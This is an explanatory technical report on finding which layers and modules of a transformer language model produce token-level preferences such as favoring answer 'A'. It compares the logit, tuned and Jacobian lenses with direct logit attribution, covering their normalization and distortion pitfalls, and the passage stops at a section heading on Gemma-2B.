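# Locating a Language Model's Bias with Vocabulary Projection and Ablation

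## Transformers, logits and what counts as a bias

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some differences between these scores are unrelated to the right answer. For example, a model may score "A" above "B" in a multiple-choice test whichever option is correct, or "he" above "she" after a job title that fits either. A localization is the claim that particular layers or modules produce such a preference. Research on localization belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

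The preference for "A" is the easiest to see. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made four versions of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subject areas. In each version, they rearranged the options so that the right answer had the same letter in every question. A model with no preference would score about the same on all four. With five solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, fell by 56.9 percentage points when the right answer moved from "(A)" to "(B)". Without the examples, the gap between its best and worst letters was 15.3 points, so the examples account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

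Large models show much less of this. For GPT-5.2, Li and colleagues measured gaps of 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the style of prompt, and they describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune. The gap can be larger in other languages, and was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Models also differ in which letter they favor. In *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of models' knowledge about France, the base version of Gemma-4-E2B mostly picked "A" when the prompt held no solved examples, while other models leaned toward "B", "C" or "D". Adding solved examples removed most of Gemma's preference but had the opposite effect on Qwen3-1.7B.

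Accuracy figures like these show that a model has a preference, but not which part of the network produces it. Locating that part requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes a score from a prompt.

### From prompt to probabilities

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens. A multiple-choice prompt usually ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. In *Anchored Answers*, a study of why GPT-2 favors the first option, Li and Gao (2024) note that GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for "A" with and without a leading space. A researcher has to decide which one to count.

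The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Older models such as GPT-2 add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt. Most newer models encode position later, inside the attention computation, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods. Each position in the prompt now has a hidden state, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in the largest. This first hidden state is called x_0.

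The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and both work by addition. Each computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state. If a_l is the vector from the attention sublayer of layer l, and m_l the vector from its MLP, then the hidden state after that layer is

x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

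*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In its terminology, which most of the field has adopted, a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes the hidden state as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output. A module is anything that adds a vector to the stream, whether an attention sublayer, a single head within one, or an MLP.

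Attention moves information between positions. An attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the hidden states at those positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that letting each head add its own vector to the stream is equivalent to the usual textbook formula, which joins the heads' results before the last multiplication. Researchers can therefore study one head at a time. In a multiple-choice prompt, for example, a head at the final position could carry over information from the position of option "A".

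An MLP processes each position independently. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a list of activations (one for each "neuron"), and multiplies these by a second matrix. The output is therefore a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, with weights that depend on the input. If one of the fixed vectors points toward the token "A", the MLP pushes toward "A" whenever that neuron has a positive activation.

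Applied over all L layers, the update gives the last hidden state as a plain sum:

x_L = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

This sum is exact. Each layer also normalizes its input before using it, a step that Zhang and colleagues, like many others, leave out of their equations. The sum still holds without it because a_l and m_l stand for whatever the modules actually add.

The terms of the sum are not independent of one another, though. Every module computes its output from what earlier modules have added, so a change to a_3 can alter m_3, a_4, m_4 and everything after them. A module can thus influence the answer through its own term and through the terms of later modules. In most current models, the MLP takes its input after attention has made its addition. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which both parts of a layer start from the same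 x_(l-1), so a change to a_3 can alter later layers but not m_3.

To predict the next token, the model uses only the last hidden state at the last position, here the colon after "Answer". It first applies the final normalization to this vector. One variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. GPT-2 uses an older variant, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry beforehand and adds a learned vector afterwards. The model then takes the dot product of the normalized vector with each column of the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is the corresponding token's score, or logit.

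Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(A) = e^logit(A) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary.

### The logit difference

The standard measure of a preference between two tokens is the difference of their logits:

D = logit(A) − logit(B)

D has a direct meaning in terms of probability. In the ratio of p(A) to p(B) the two Z's cancel, which leaves e^logit(A) / e^logit(B), or e^D. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

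D = ln( p(A) / p(B) )

so the logit difference is the log of the odds between the two tokens. Since Z has dropped out, no other token's score affects it. The table shows this for an invented vocabulary of three tokens. Between the two cases only the logit of "The" changes.

| Token | Logit, case 1 | Probability | Logit, case 2 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 66.5% | 4 | 11.7% |
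| B | 2 | 9.0% | 2 | 1.6% |
| The | 3 | 24.5% | 6 | 86.7% |

The gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B" shrinks from 57.5 percentage points to 10.1, but D is 2 in both cases, so "A" remains e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely as "B". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average D of about 3.5 for a real model choosing the right one of two names, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

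The structure of the residual stream is another reason to prefer D. D is the dot product of the normalized final hidden state with a single vector, the unembedding column for "A" minus the column for "B". Apart from the normalization, each vector that a module adds to the stream therefore changes D by a fixed amount, whatever the other modules have added. This isn't true of probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a module that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. A single logit is also an unreliable measure, because adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary doesn't change the model's output. Subtraction removes that arbitrary baseline, along with the effect of any module that raises all the answer letters equally.

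D can rise because the logit for "A" went up or because the logit for "B" went down, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately to find out which. They also warn about interventions that simply damage the model. Damage tends to even out the logits, so D falls toward zero, which someone trying to remove a preference could mistake for success. D also doesn't measure how the two letters rank against the rest of the vocabulary. In the second case above, "A" scores well above "B", yet the model would answer "The". For this reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities. Logits reveal modules that lower an answer's score, an effect that softmax can shrink to almost nothing, while probabilities show whether the model is likely to output either letter.

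A token-level preference is a tendency to score one token above another where the task gives no reason to. A positive D on one prompt is not enough to show a preference for "A", because "A" may be the right answer, so researchers usually reorder the options and compare. Suppose D is +5 when the right answer is at "A" and −1 when the same answer is at "B". If the effects of the preference and the question's content add, the preference is the average, +2, and the content moves D by 3 in either direction. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to probabilities. They take the model's next-token probabilities for the k answer letters, rescale them to sum to 1, average the result for "A" over shuffled orders of the options and subtract 1/k, the value for a model without a preference.

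Shuffling the answer options can show that the obvious interpretation of a result is wrong. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) describes 13 models that seemed to always answer "Yes". Shuffling the options revealed that 11 of them were answering "A", the original label for "Yes".

Even then, the cause remains open. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "token-level bias", where a model favors a letter because that token is common in text ("A" is also an English article), from "positional bias", where it favors an option for its place in the list. As long as "A" always labels the first option, both biases affect the same token's score, so D does not distinguish them. The term token-level preference, as used here, covers both biases because it describes the scores, not what caused them.

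### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has three uses in this literature, and all three can appear in the same paragraph of a paper. In the title of *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, it means the model's preference. Social bias is also bias in this sense, such as when a model scores "he" higher than "she" after "nurse" or "engineer" although nothing in the sentence indicates the person's gender.

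In statistics, "bias" means a systematic error in a measurement, and the tools researchers use to examine a model's internals have such errors. The logit lens, for instance, applies the final normalization and the unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lens often returns gibberish in early layers because the hidden state there is not yet in the form the unembedding is built for. A lens might therefore show a lead for "A" at a layer where the model's own computation contains none. We call this kind of error lens distortion and reserve "bias" for the model's preference.

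Finally, programmers use "bias" for a set of learned numbers. Many parts of a neural network multiply their input by a matrix W and add a constant vector b, called the bias vector. It need not have anything to do with prejudice or error. Elhage and colleagues leave bias vectors out of their equations because one can fold them into the weights by giving the hidden state an extra entry that always equals 1. A bias vector can still contribute to a preference. The one that LayerNorm adds just before the unembedding is the same on every prompt, so it always shifts D by the same amount.

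To find which modules a preference comes from, researchers can use the model's unembedding to compute how much the vector a module adds to the residual stream raises the logit of "A" relative to that of "B". Or they can ablate the module by replacing its output with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt, then run the rest of the model and measure how much D changes.

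## Projecting each layer's hidden state onto the vocabulary

With the logit lens, a researcher can treat the hidden state after any layer as if it were the last one. Following a preference for "A" over "B" through the network takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at the last position, at the start and after every layer (x_0 to x_L).
2. Apply the final normalization to each saved state, using that state's own root mean square.
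3. Take the dot product of each result with the unembedding columns for "A" and "B", and subtract the second number from the first.
4. Plot the differences by depth.

If N stands for the final normalization and w for the column for "A" minus the column for "B", the reading after layer l is

D_l = w · N(x_l)

The last reading, D_L, is the model's actual D. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows precisely what the earlier readings mean. It expresses the logits as a function of x_l plus everything that later layers add to it, and derives the logit lens by setting those additions to zero. D_12 is therefore the logit difference that the model would produce without the layers after the twelfth.

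The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the first layers, the top-scoring tokens were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they became words of the right type, and then better guesses. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates. For instance, after "model with 175", where the next word in the text is "billion", the projection gave "million" at an intermediate depth, and the model's final prediction was a comma.

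Other predictions appeared only in the last few layers. In a prompt that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the earlier layers.

It isn't obvious that the lens should work. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could do the same computation as GPT-2 even if every layer first rotated the hidden state arbitrarily. The rotations would lose no information, but multiplying the intermediate states by the unembedding would produce nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same directions in use. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones.

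Not all published curves are computed as described above. For its plots, *interpreting GPT* normalizes each hidden state but leaves out the learned factors of the final normalization. Those factors change how much each entry of the hidden state contributes to D, so two papers can show different "logit lens" curves for the same model.

### Running totals and steps

A logit lens curve is cumulative. The state x_20 contains the embedding and everything the first 20 layers added, so a high D_20 does not mean that layer 20 produced it. Suppose D_l is close to 0 up to layer 11, jumps to 2.9 after layer 12, then rises slowly to 3.1 by layer 20 and declines a little afterwards. Most of the increase happened at layer 12, but someone looking for the peak would pick layer 20, which contributed almost nothing.

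The step from one reading to the next, D_l − D_(l-1), is a better guide than the height of the curve. It still covers a whole layer, with an attention sublayer and an MLP. To separate them, a researcher can take an extra reading between the two, from x_(l-1) + a_l. The rise up to that point goes with attention, and the rise from there to x_l goes with the MLP. (In the parallel design that McGrath and colleagues studied, the model itself never computes this midpoint, and the order of the two additions is arbitrary.)

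A jump in the lens curve at the last position shows where information arrived, but the model may have computed it at a much earlier layer and a different position. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment of a newer lens described below, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". According to the review, MLPs look up "basketball" at the position of "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the model has processed the words that make the sport relevant. Attention later retrieves "basketball" at the last position. A lens curve there would jump at the attention sublayer that copies the fact and would not show the MLPs' contribution. In a multiple-choice prompt, a jump toward "A" at an attention sublayer could likewise come from something that earlier layers computed at the position of the first option.

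### A late loss in letter counting

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) investigates why language models can't count letters, using readings taken before the attention sublayer and before the MLP of each layer. The prompts have the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right answer is 1, 2 or 3. Models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. LLaMA's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers, while Qwen and Gemma overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically "1", which is a token-level preference much like the one for "A".

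The models' hidden states did contain information about the correct count. Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the count from these states. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate in most layers. They were less accurate at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

The lens readings cover about 100 prompts that the models got wrong. At each point in the network, Datta and colleagues computed the probability of the answer the model gave minus the probability of the right one. This gap widened mostly at the end. The table shows how much each module widened it on average, in percentage points.

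| Module | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention of the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP of the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Reading only after each whole layer would have shown a single jump in the last layer of each model. The extra reading shows that the MLP accounts for nearly all of that jump in LLaMA and about half of it in Qwen.

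Datta and colleagues conclude that these late modules suppress the correct answer. Their curve alone doesn't establish this, because they kept only prompts with wrong answers, so the gap had to end up positive. If the lens gives every number a tiny probability in the middle of the network, the gap starts near zero and must widen somewhere, even if the late modules only raise "1" without lowering the right count. Plotting the two logits separately would show whether the modules lower the right count or only raise "1". The paper does have some other evidence of suppression. When the researchers replaced the output of one late attention head in Qwen with its output on a prompt that does have the answer in question, that answer became less likely.

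There are two more reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, they are differences in probability, which don't measure a module's push as evenly as D does. Second, Datta and colleagues normalize each state with the "corresponding" normalization layer, which for a state in the middle of the network appears to be the one that belongs to the next module. Each normalization layer has its own learned factors, so two neighboring readings can differ even if nothing relevant changed between them.

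### The normalization trap

Using the final normalization throughout avoids that problem but leaves another, because the lens rescales each state separately. With RMSNorm, every reading is a fraction:

D_l = r_l / s_l

Here s_l, the scale of the stream, is the root mean square of x_l. The numerator r_l, the raw difference, is the dot product of x_l with w after multiplying each entry of w by the corresponding learned factor. A module changes r_l only if it writes toward "A" or "B", but it can change s_l by writing in any direction that makes the hidden state larger or smaller.

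The table shows what follows from this, with invented numbers for the end of a 22-layer model.

| Reading | Raw difference | Scale | Lens reading | Raw difference ÷ final scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After layer 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| After layer 21 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| After layer 22 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At layer 21 the lens reading falls from 3.0 to 1.5 because the layer adds a large vector unrelated to the preference for "A", which doubles the scale. The raw difference stays at 3.0, so the layer hasn't reduced the preference, although the curve makes it look that way. The next layer does strengthen the preference, raising the raw difference by a third, but the curve barely moves. Conversely, if a module cancels a large, unrelated part of the hidden state, the scale drops and the preference appears to grow.

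A model cut off after layer 21 would have a logit difference of 1.5, but this reading doesn't measure what the layers added to the hidden state. To measure that, a researcher can divide every raw difference by the scale of the last hidden state, as in the right-hand column. The curve still ends at the model's actual D, and every step now corresponds to something a layer added toward "A" or "B". The same division also lets the researcher split D among individual modules. All of this holds for LayerNorm too, with the standard deviation as the scale and a constant added to every reading.

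The scale can depend on very few numbers. Belrose and colleagues note that hidden states often have a few entries that vary far more than the rest, and that these are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden state from that layer on. For example, if a state of 5,000 numbers has a root mean square of 1 and two of them are changed to 100, the root mean square rises to about 2.2. Every lens reading then falls by more than half, although the other 4,998 numbers are unchanged.

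Zhang and colleagues' equations leave out normalization, so they don't show this effect. A simple precaution is to plot the scale next to the lens curve. If the two mirror each other, the curve is probably weak evidence about the preference.

### Directions that change with depth

Rescaling only affects the size of a reading. The lens can also use the wrong direction, because it applies w, the direction that separates "A" from "B" at the end of the network, to every earlier layer, where a different direction may separate them.

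GPT-2 is a favorable case for this assumption. By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the lens extracts little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Belrose and colleagues later reported that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often the input token. For a multiple-choice prompt, that would be the colon after "Answer".

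Belrose and colleagues studied how hidden states change with depth in Pythia 12B by computing each layer's covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together across many texts. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other. They call this representational drift. The drift remained after they removed the two extreme entries, and the matrix often changed sharply at the last layer.

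Drift can make the lens misleading in two ways. First, a layer's hidden state might already encode a strong preference for "A" along some direction u that later layers will convert into w. If u is at right angles to w, the lens gives a value of zero at that layer, and the preference seems to originate in the layer that converts it. Second, an early layer might use a direction close to w to represent something else, such as the presence of a list in the prompt, in which case the lens shows a preference that doesn't exist yet.

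Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens favors some tokens over others in a systematic way, and measured by how much. At each layer, they averaged the lens's probabilities over all positions in a large body of text, which gives one average probability q_l(v) for each token v. They did the same for the model's actual output to get p(v). If the lens had no systematic error, the two would agree for every token. As a measure of the disagreement they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

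KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q_l(v) )

with the sum taken over the vocabulary. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Four bits means that, for the tokens the model tends to predict, the lens's average probability is too low by a factor of 16 (in the geometric mean, weighted by p). For comparison, Belrose and colleagues computed the divergence between the outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, and got 0.0068 bits.

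They call this quantity the "bias" of the lens, but this report uses the term "lens distortion". Distortion can shift a preference curve. Suppose that at layer 10 the lens always makes "A" four times too likely and "B" half as likely as it should be. The odds of "A" against "B" are then 8 times too high, which adds ln 8, or about 2.1, to D_10. If the error is different at layer 11, the curve moves even though the model's preference hasn't changed. But a KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so we can't tell from a value of 4 bits how large the error is for any particular pair of tokens. It could be large for commas and negligible for "A" and "B".

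This kind of error is a bigger problem when studying preferences than when studying knowledge. To find where a model settles on the right answer, a researcher can put the same answer at "A" in one prompt and at "B" in another, then subtract one curve from the other. This cancels any error that is the same on both prompts, but it also cancels a token-level preference, which is the same on both prompts too. Averaging the two curves keeps both the preference and the error. A researcher could estimate the error from unrelated text and subtract it, but this helps only if the lens makes the same error on ordinary text as on multiple-choice prompts.

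### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair, the tuned lens. Before applying the usual final steps, it passes the hidden state through a learned matrix T_l and adds a learned vector c_l:

tuned D_l = w · N(T_l x_l + c_l)

Each layer has its own matrix and vector, together called a translator. The matrix is meant to undo the drift by mapping directions at layer l onto their counterparts at the last layer. The vector approximates what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero.

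The translators learn from ordinary text while the model stays fixed. Training adjusts T_l and c_l to minimize the KL divergence between the tuned lens's distribution and the model's final output distribution, averaged over positions. Belrose and colleagues used the model's output as the target, rather than the actual next token, so that the translators would have no incentive to learn things about language that the model doesn't know. They ran 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

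The tuned lens had much less distortion than the logit lens and consistently predicted the final output better. In a causal test, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's output, then erased each one in the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

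The effect of a learned lens on a curve seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens raised the accuracy of readings from the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. When the model completed a phrase containing "best of times" with "worst", the tuned lens showed the process beginning six layers earlier than the logit lens did. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant effect on its results from switching lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions, but this was an exploratory check with a single training run.

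An earlier onset isn't necessarily more accurate, because the translator is trained to predict the final output from x_l and can use anything in x_l that correlates with that output, including information the model hasn't yet acted on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) relays a criticism by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic that when a prompt requires an intermediate step the model doesn't write out, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. For example, on a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the lens might show "Paris" at a layer where the model has only computed "France".

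Because a tuned lens skips ahead, the more constant a preference is across prompts, the less the lens helps locate its source. If an MLP at layer 20 added the same vector on every prompt, and that vector raised D by 2, the logit lens would show a step at layer 20 (setting drift and normalization aside). The tuned lens's translators for layers 1 to 19, however, would learn to supply this fixed addition through c_l, since the final output always contains it. The tuned lens would then show the preference from the first layer onward, with no step at layer 20.

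Something similar happens when the early hidden states contain little information about the next token. If x_l had none, a translator could do no better than give the model's average output distribution everywhere, since that minimizes the average KL divergence. The tuned D_l would then be the log of the ratio between the average probabilities the model gives "A" and "B" in ordinary text, whatever the prompt. This fits a pattern in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), where common tokens dominated the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens but were a minority under the logit lens. The paper considers the logit lens less trustworthy in those layers, but it also raises the possibility that training the translators introduced the common tokens.

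### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced an alternative that doesn't learn to predict the output, the Jacobian lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how it works. A small change to the hidden state at layer l passes through the remaining layers and changes the last hidden state, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the size and direction of that change. It depends on the prompt, so the method averages it over many prompts and positions:

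J_l = average over prompts and positions t of Σ ∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_l(t)

where the sum runs over t and the positions t′ that follow it. The reading is

Jacobian D_l = w · N(J_l x_l)

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens.

The Jacobian lens differs from the tuned lens in that its matrix is a derivative rather than a regression. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, a regression captures "many correlated concepts that might be computed by downstream computation". A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off the further processing that a real thought of "basketball" would. It should therefore show what the hidden state contains now and leave out what later layers will compute from it. J_l likewise leaves out the constant vector until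 layer 20 has written it, because the derivative of a constant is zero. In this respect, the Jacobian lens suits a constant preference better than the tuned lens does.

This lens takes more computation to set up than the logit lens, but only once per model. Each prompt requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) for each entry in the hidden state. For a hidden state with 4,000 entries, the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used would require 4 million backward passes. According to the review, 10 prompts work almost as well, which would reduce the total to 40,000. The reviewer's team used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B and later fitted the lens to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight GPUs.

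The evidence that this lens works better than the logit lens comes mostly from tests that look for an unspoken intermediate concept. The reviewer found Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons persuasive and reproduced their core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, including the tests on multilingual prompts and typos. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer attributes to a possible mistake in the setup or to a weaker model. The reviewer also expects the lens to produce false positives and notes that it can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. This last limit doesn't matter for letters such as "A" and "B".

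For preferences between answer letters, a more important detail in the review is that versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the effect on a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests. Most of the advantage came from including later tokens. D concerns only the very next token, so including later ones would do little to improve a curve of D. It may even make the curve worse, since J_l mixes the effect on the answer letter with effects on whatever the model would write afterwards.

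*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a modest difference between the two lenses on another model, Minerva-7B. It used both to look for tokens that are present inside the network but suppressed before the output. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the layers, the Jacobian lens found such a token on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The Jacobian lens also found slightly more at other depths. The paper adds that a higher count doesn't by itself show which lens is right, because the extra finds could be errors.

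### A failed replication on GPT-2

In a 2026 online post, a self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, using 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, it typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

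The author appears to have used the right method. The author rewrote the code but checked that an identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly and that the derivatives matched a direct numerical calculation. Neither version of the lens involves any training beyond averaging Jacobians. The author averaged them over 30 text sequences, then over 150, with nearly the same result. If 10 prompts are almost enough, as the review reports, the smaller sample doesn't explain the failure. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence, where hidden states are unusual, had a much larger effect. It improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better everywhere.

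The test differed from those of Gurnee and colleagues. It scored the next token and, at one layer, the five tokens after it, but not intermediate concepts, and it used two small models from the family on which the logit lens works unusually well. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts in large models. It is more relevant to preference curves, which also concern the next token, and gives no reason to prefer the Jacobian lens for them on a model like GPT-2.

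The attempt also showed that rank-based scores have a weakness, because a lens can get good ranks by always favoring common tokens. When the author set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_l to zero, the Jacobian lens then scored best at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

Part of this advantage for common tokens comes from the learned vector that GPT-2's final normalization adds to every hidden state. The author measured a correlation of 0.66 between the amount this vector adds to a token's logit and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing the vector worsened the typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The vector also shifts every D_l by the same amount, so the curve can start above zero before any module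 has written toward "A", but the steps between layers are unaffected.

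## Dividing the preference among attention and MLP modules

A logit lens curve can narrow a jump down to one attention sublayer or MLP, but its steps also depend on how the scale of the stream changes along the way. Direct logit attribution avoids this by splitting the model's final D into one term per module. It relies on the last hidden state, x_L, being the sum of the embedding and every module's output. Let s be the scale of x_L, g the list of learned factors in the final normalization, and ⊙ the multiplication of two vectors entry by entry. With RMSNorm,

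D = w · (g ⊙ x_L) / s

where w is still the unembedding column for "A" minus the column for "B". The factors can multiply w instead of x_L without changing the result, so let v = g ⊙ w. Then D = v · x_L / s, and substituting the sum gives

D = (v · x_0)/s + (v · a_1)/s + (v · m_1)/s + … + (v · a_L)/s + (v · m_L)/s

Each term is the direct contribution of one module, or of the embedding. A positive term pushes toward "A" and a negative one toward "B".

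Dividing by s is the only step that doesn't automatically separate into one term per module, because s depends on all the modules at once. But s has a single value on any one prompt, so the researcher takes that value from the actual run and uses it in every term, which is called freezing the scale. The terms then add up to exactly D.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used this to check their code. Their prompts list a dozen sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar", and end with a new sentence for the model to label. D is the log-odds of the right label against the other. On average, the sum of the terms differed from the model's own D by 0.045 in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Gao and Gao ran the models in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, so rounding probably explains the difference.

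With LayerNorm, s is the standard deviation, and the split changes in two ways. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry, which can be done separately for each module's output before the dot product with v because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. LayerNorm also adds a learned vector b at the end, which contributes a term w · b to D that belongs to no module. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, LayerNorm with a constant scale is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector.

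Some models have more constants of this kind, such as a learned number added to each token's logit. These constants hardly matter in a study of how a model finds the right answer, but a study of token-level preference needs to count them separately, because a constant push toward "A" is exactly what the researcher is looking for.

### When terms cancel

Consider an invented model with two layers and a final scale of 1.

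| Term | Contribution to D | Share of D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | +0.5 | 20% |
| Attention 1 | +2.0 | 80% |
| MLP 1 | +0.5 | 20% |
| Attention 2 | −1.2 | −48% |
| MLP 2 | +0.7 | 28% |
| Total | +2.5 | 100% |

It is better to report attention 1's contribution as +2.0, with the negative terms listed next to it, than as 80% of the preference. The other positive terms supply 68%, so the positive shares add up to 148% before attention 2 takes 48% away. Attention 1's share also depends on what the other modules do. If attention 2 contributed −2.7 instead, with the scale unchanged, D would fall to 1.0 and attention 1's share would rise to 200%, although attention 1 wrote the same vector as before. If attention 2 contributed −3.7, D would be zero and the share would be undefined. Attention 1's signed contribution would stay at +2.0 in both cases.

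Removing attention 1 would not necessarily reduce D by 80% either. Attention 2 may be erasing part of what attention 1 wrote by writing its negative. In that case, removing attention 1 would also change what attention 2 writes.

Gao and Gao's results for Qwen3-4B show how much the terms can leave out. On the intact prompts, D averaged 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in the nine layers before that +0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. Other experiments in the paper trace the answer to heads in the earlier group, despite its small direct contribution. Those heads find the labels of similar sentences and copy them to the last position, where later heads read them and write most of the result toward the logits. Gao and Gao explain that the attribution credits each part of D to the last module that wrote it. In a multiple-choice prompt, if a middle-layer head marked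 the first option and a late head turned that mark into a push toward "A", most of the credit would go to the late head.

The same thing happens when an MLP does the converting. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a head's output may line up with the answer only after a later MLP has processed it, and that no linear readout of the head can detect this. A module with a direct contribution near zero may therefore still matter. Unlike a value affected by lens distortion, the near-zero value is accurate, because the module added almost nothing along v.

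Splitting D among modules on a single prompt also mixes the preference with the content of the question. In the earlier example, D is +5 when the right answer is at "A" and −1 when the same answer is at "B", so the preference is +2. Suppose only two modules contribute.

| Module | Right answer at "A" | Right answer at "B" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention head | +3.0 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
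| MLP | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| D | +5.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

The MLP supplies nearly all of the preference. The head looks more important on the first prompt, but its contribution mostly follows the right answer. The terms add up to D on every prompt, so their averages add up to the average D. The preference therefore splits among the modules as exactly as D does.

### Early terms in Gemma-2B

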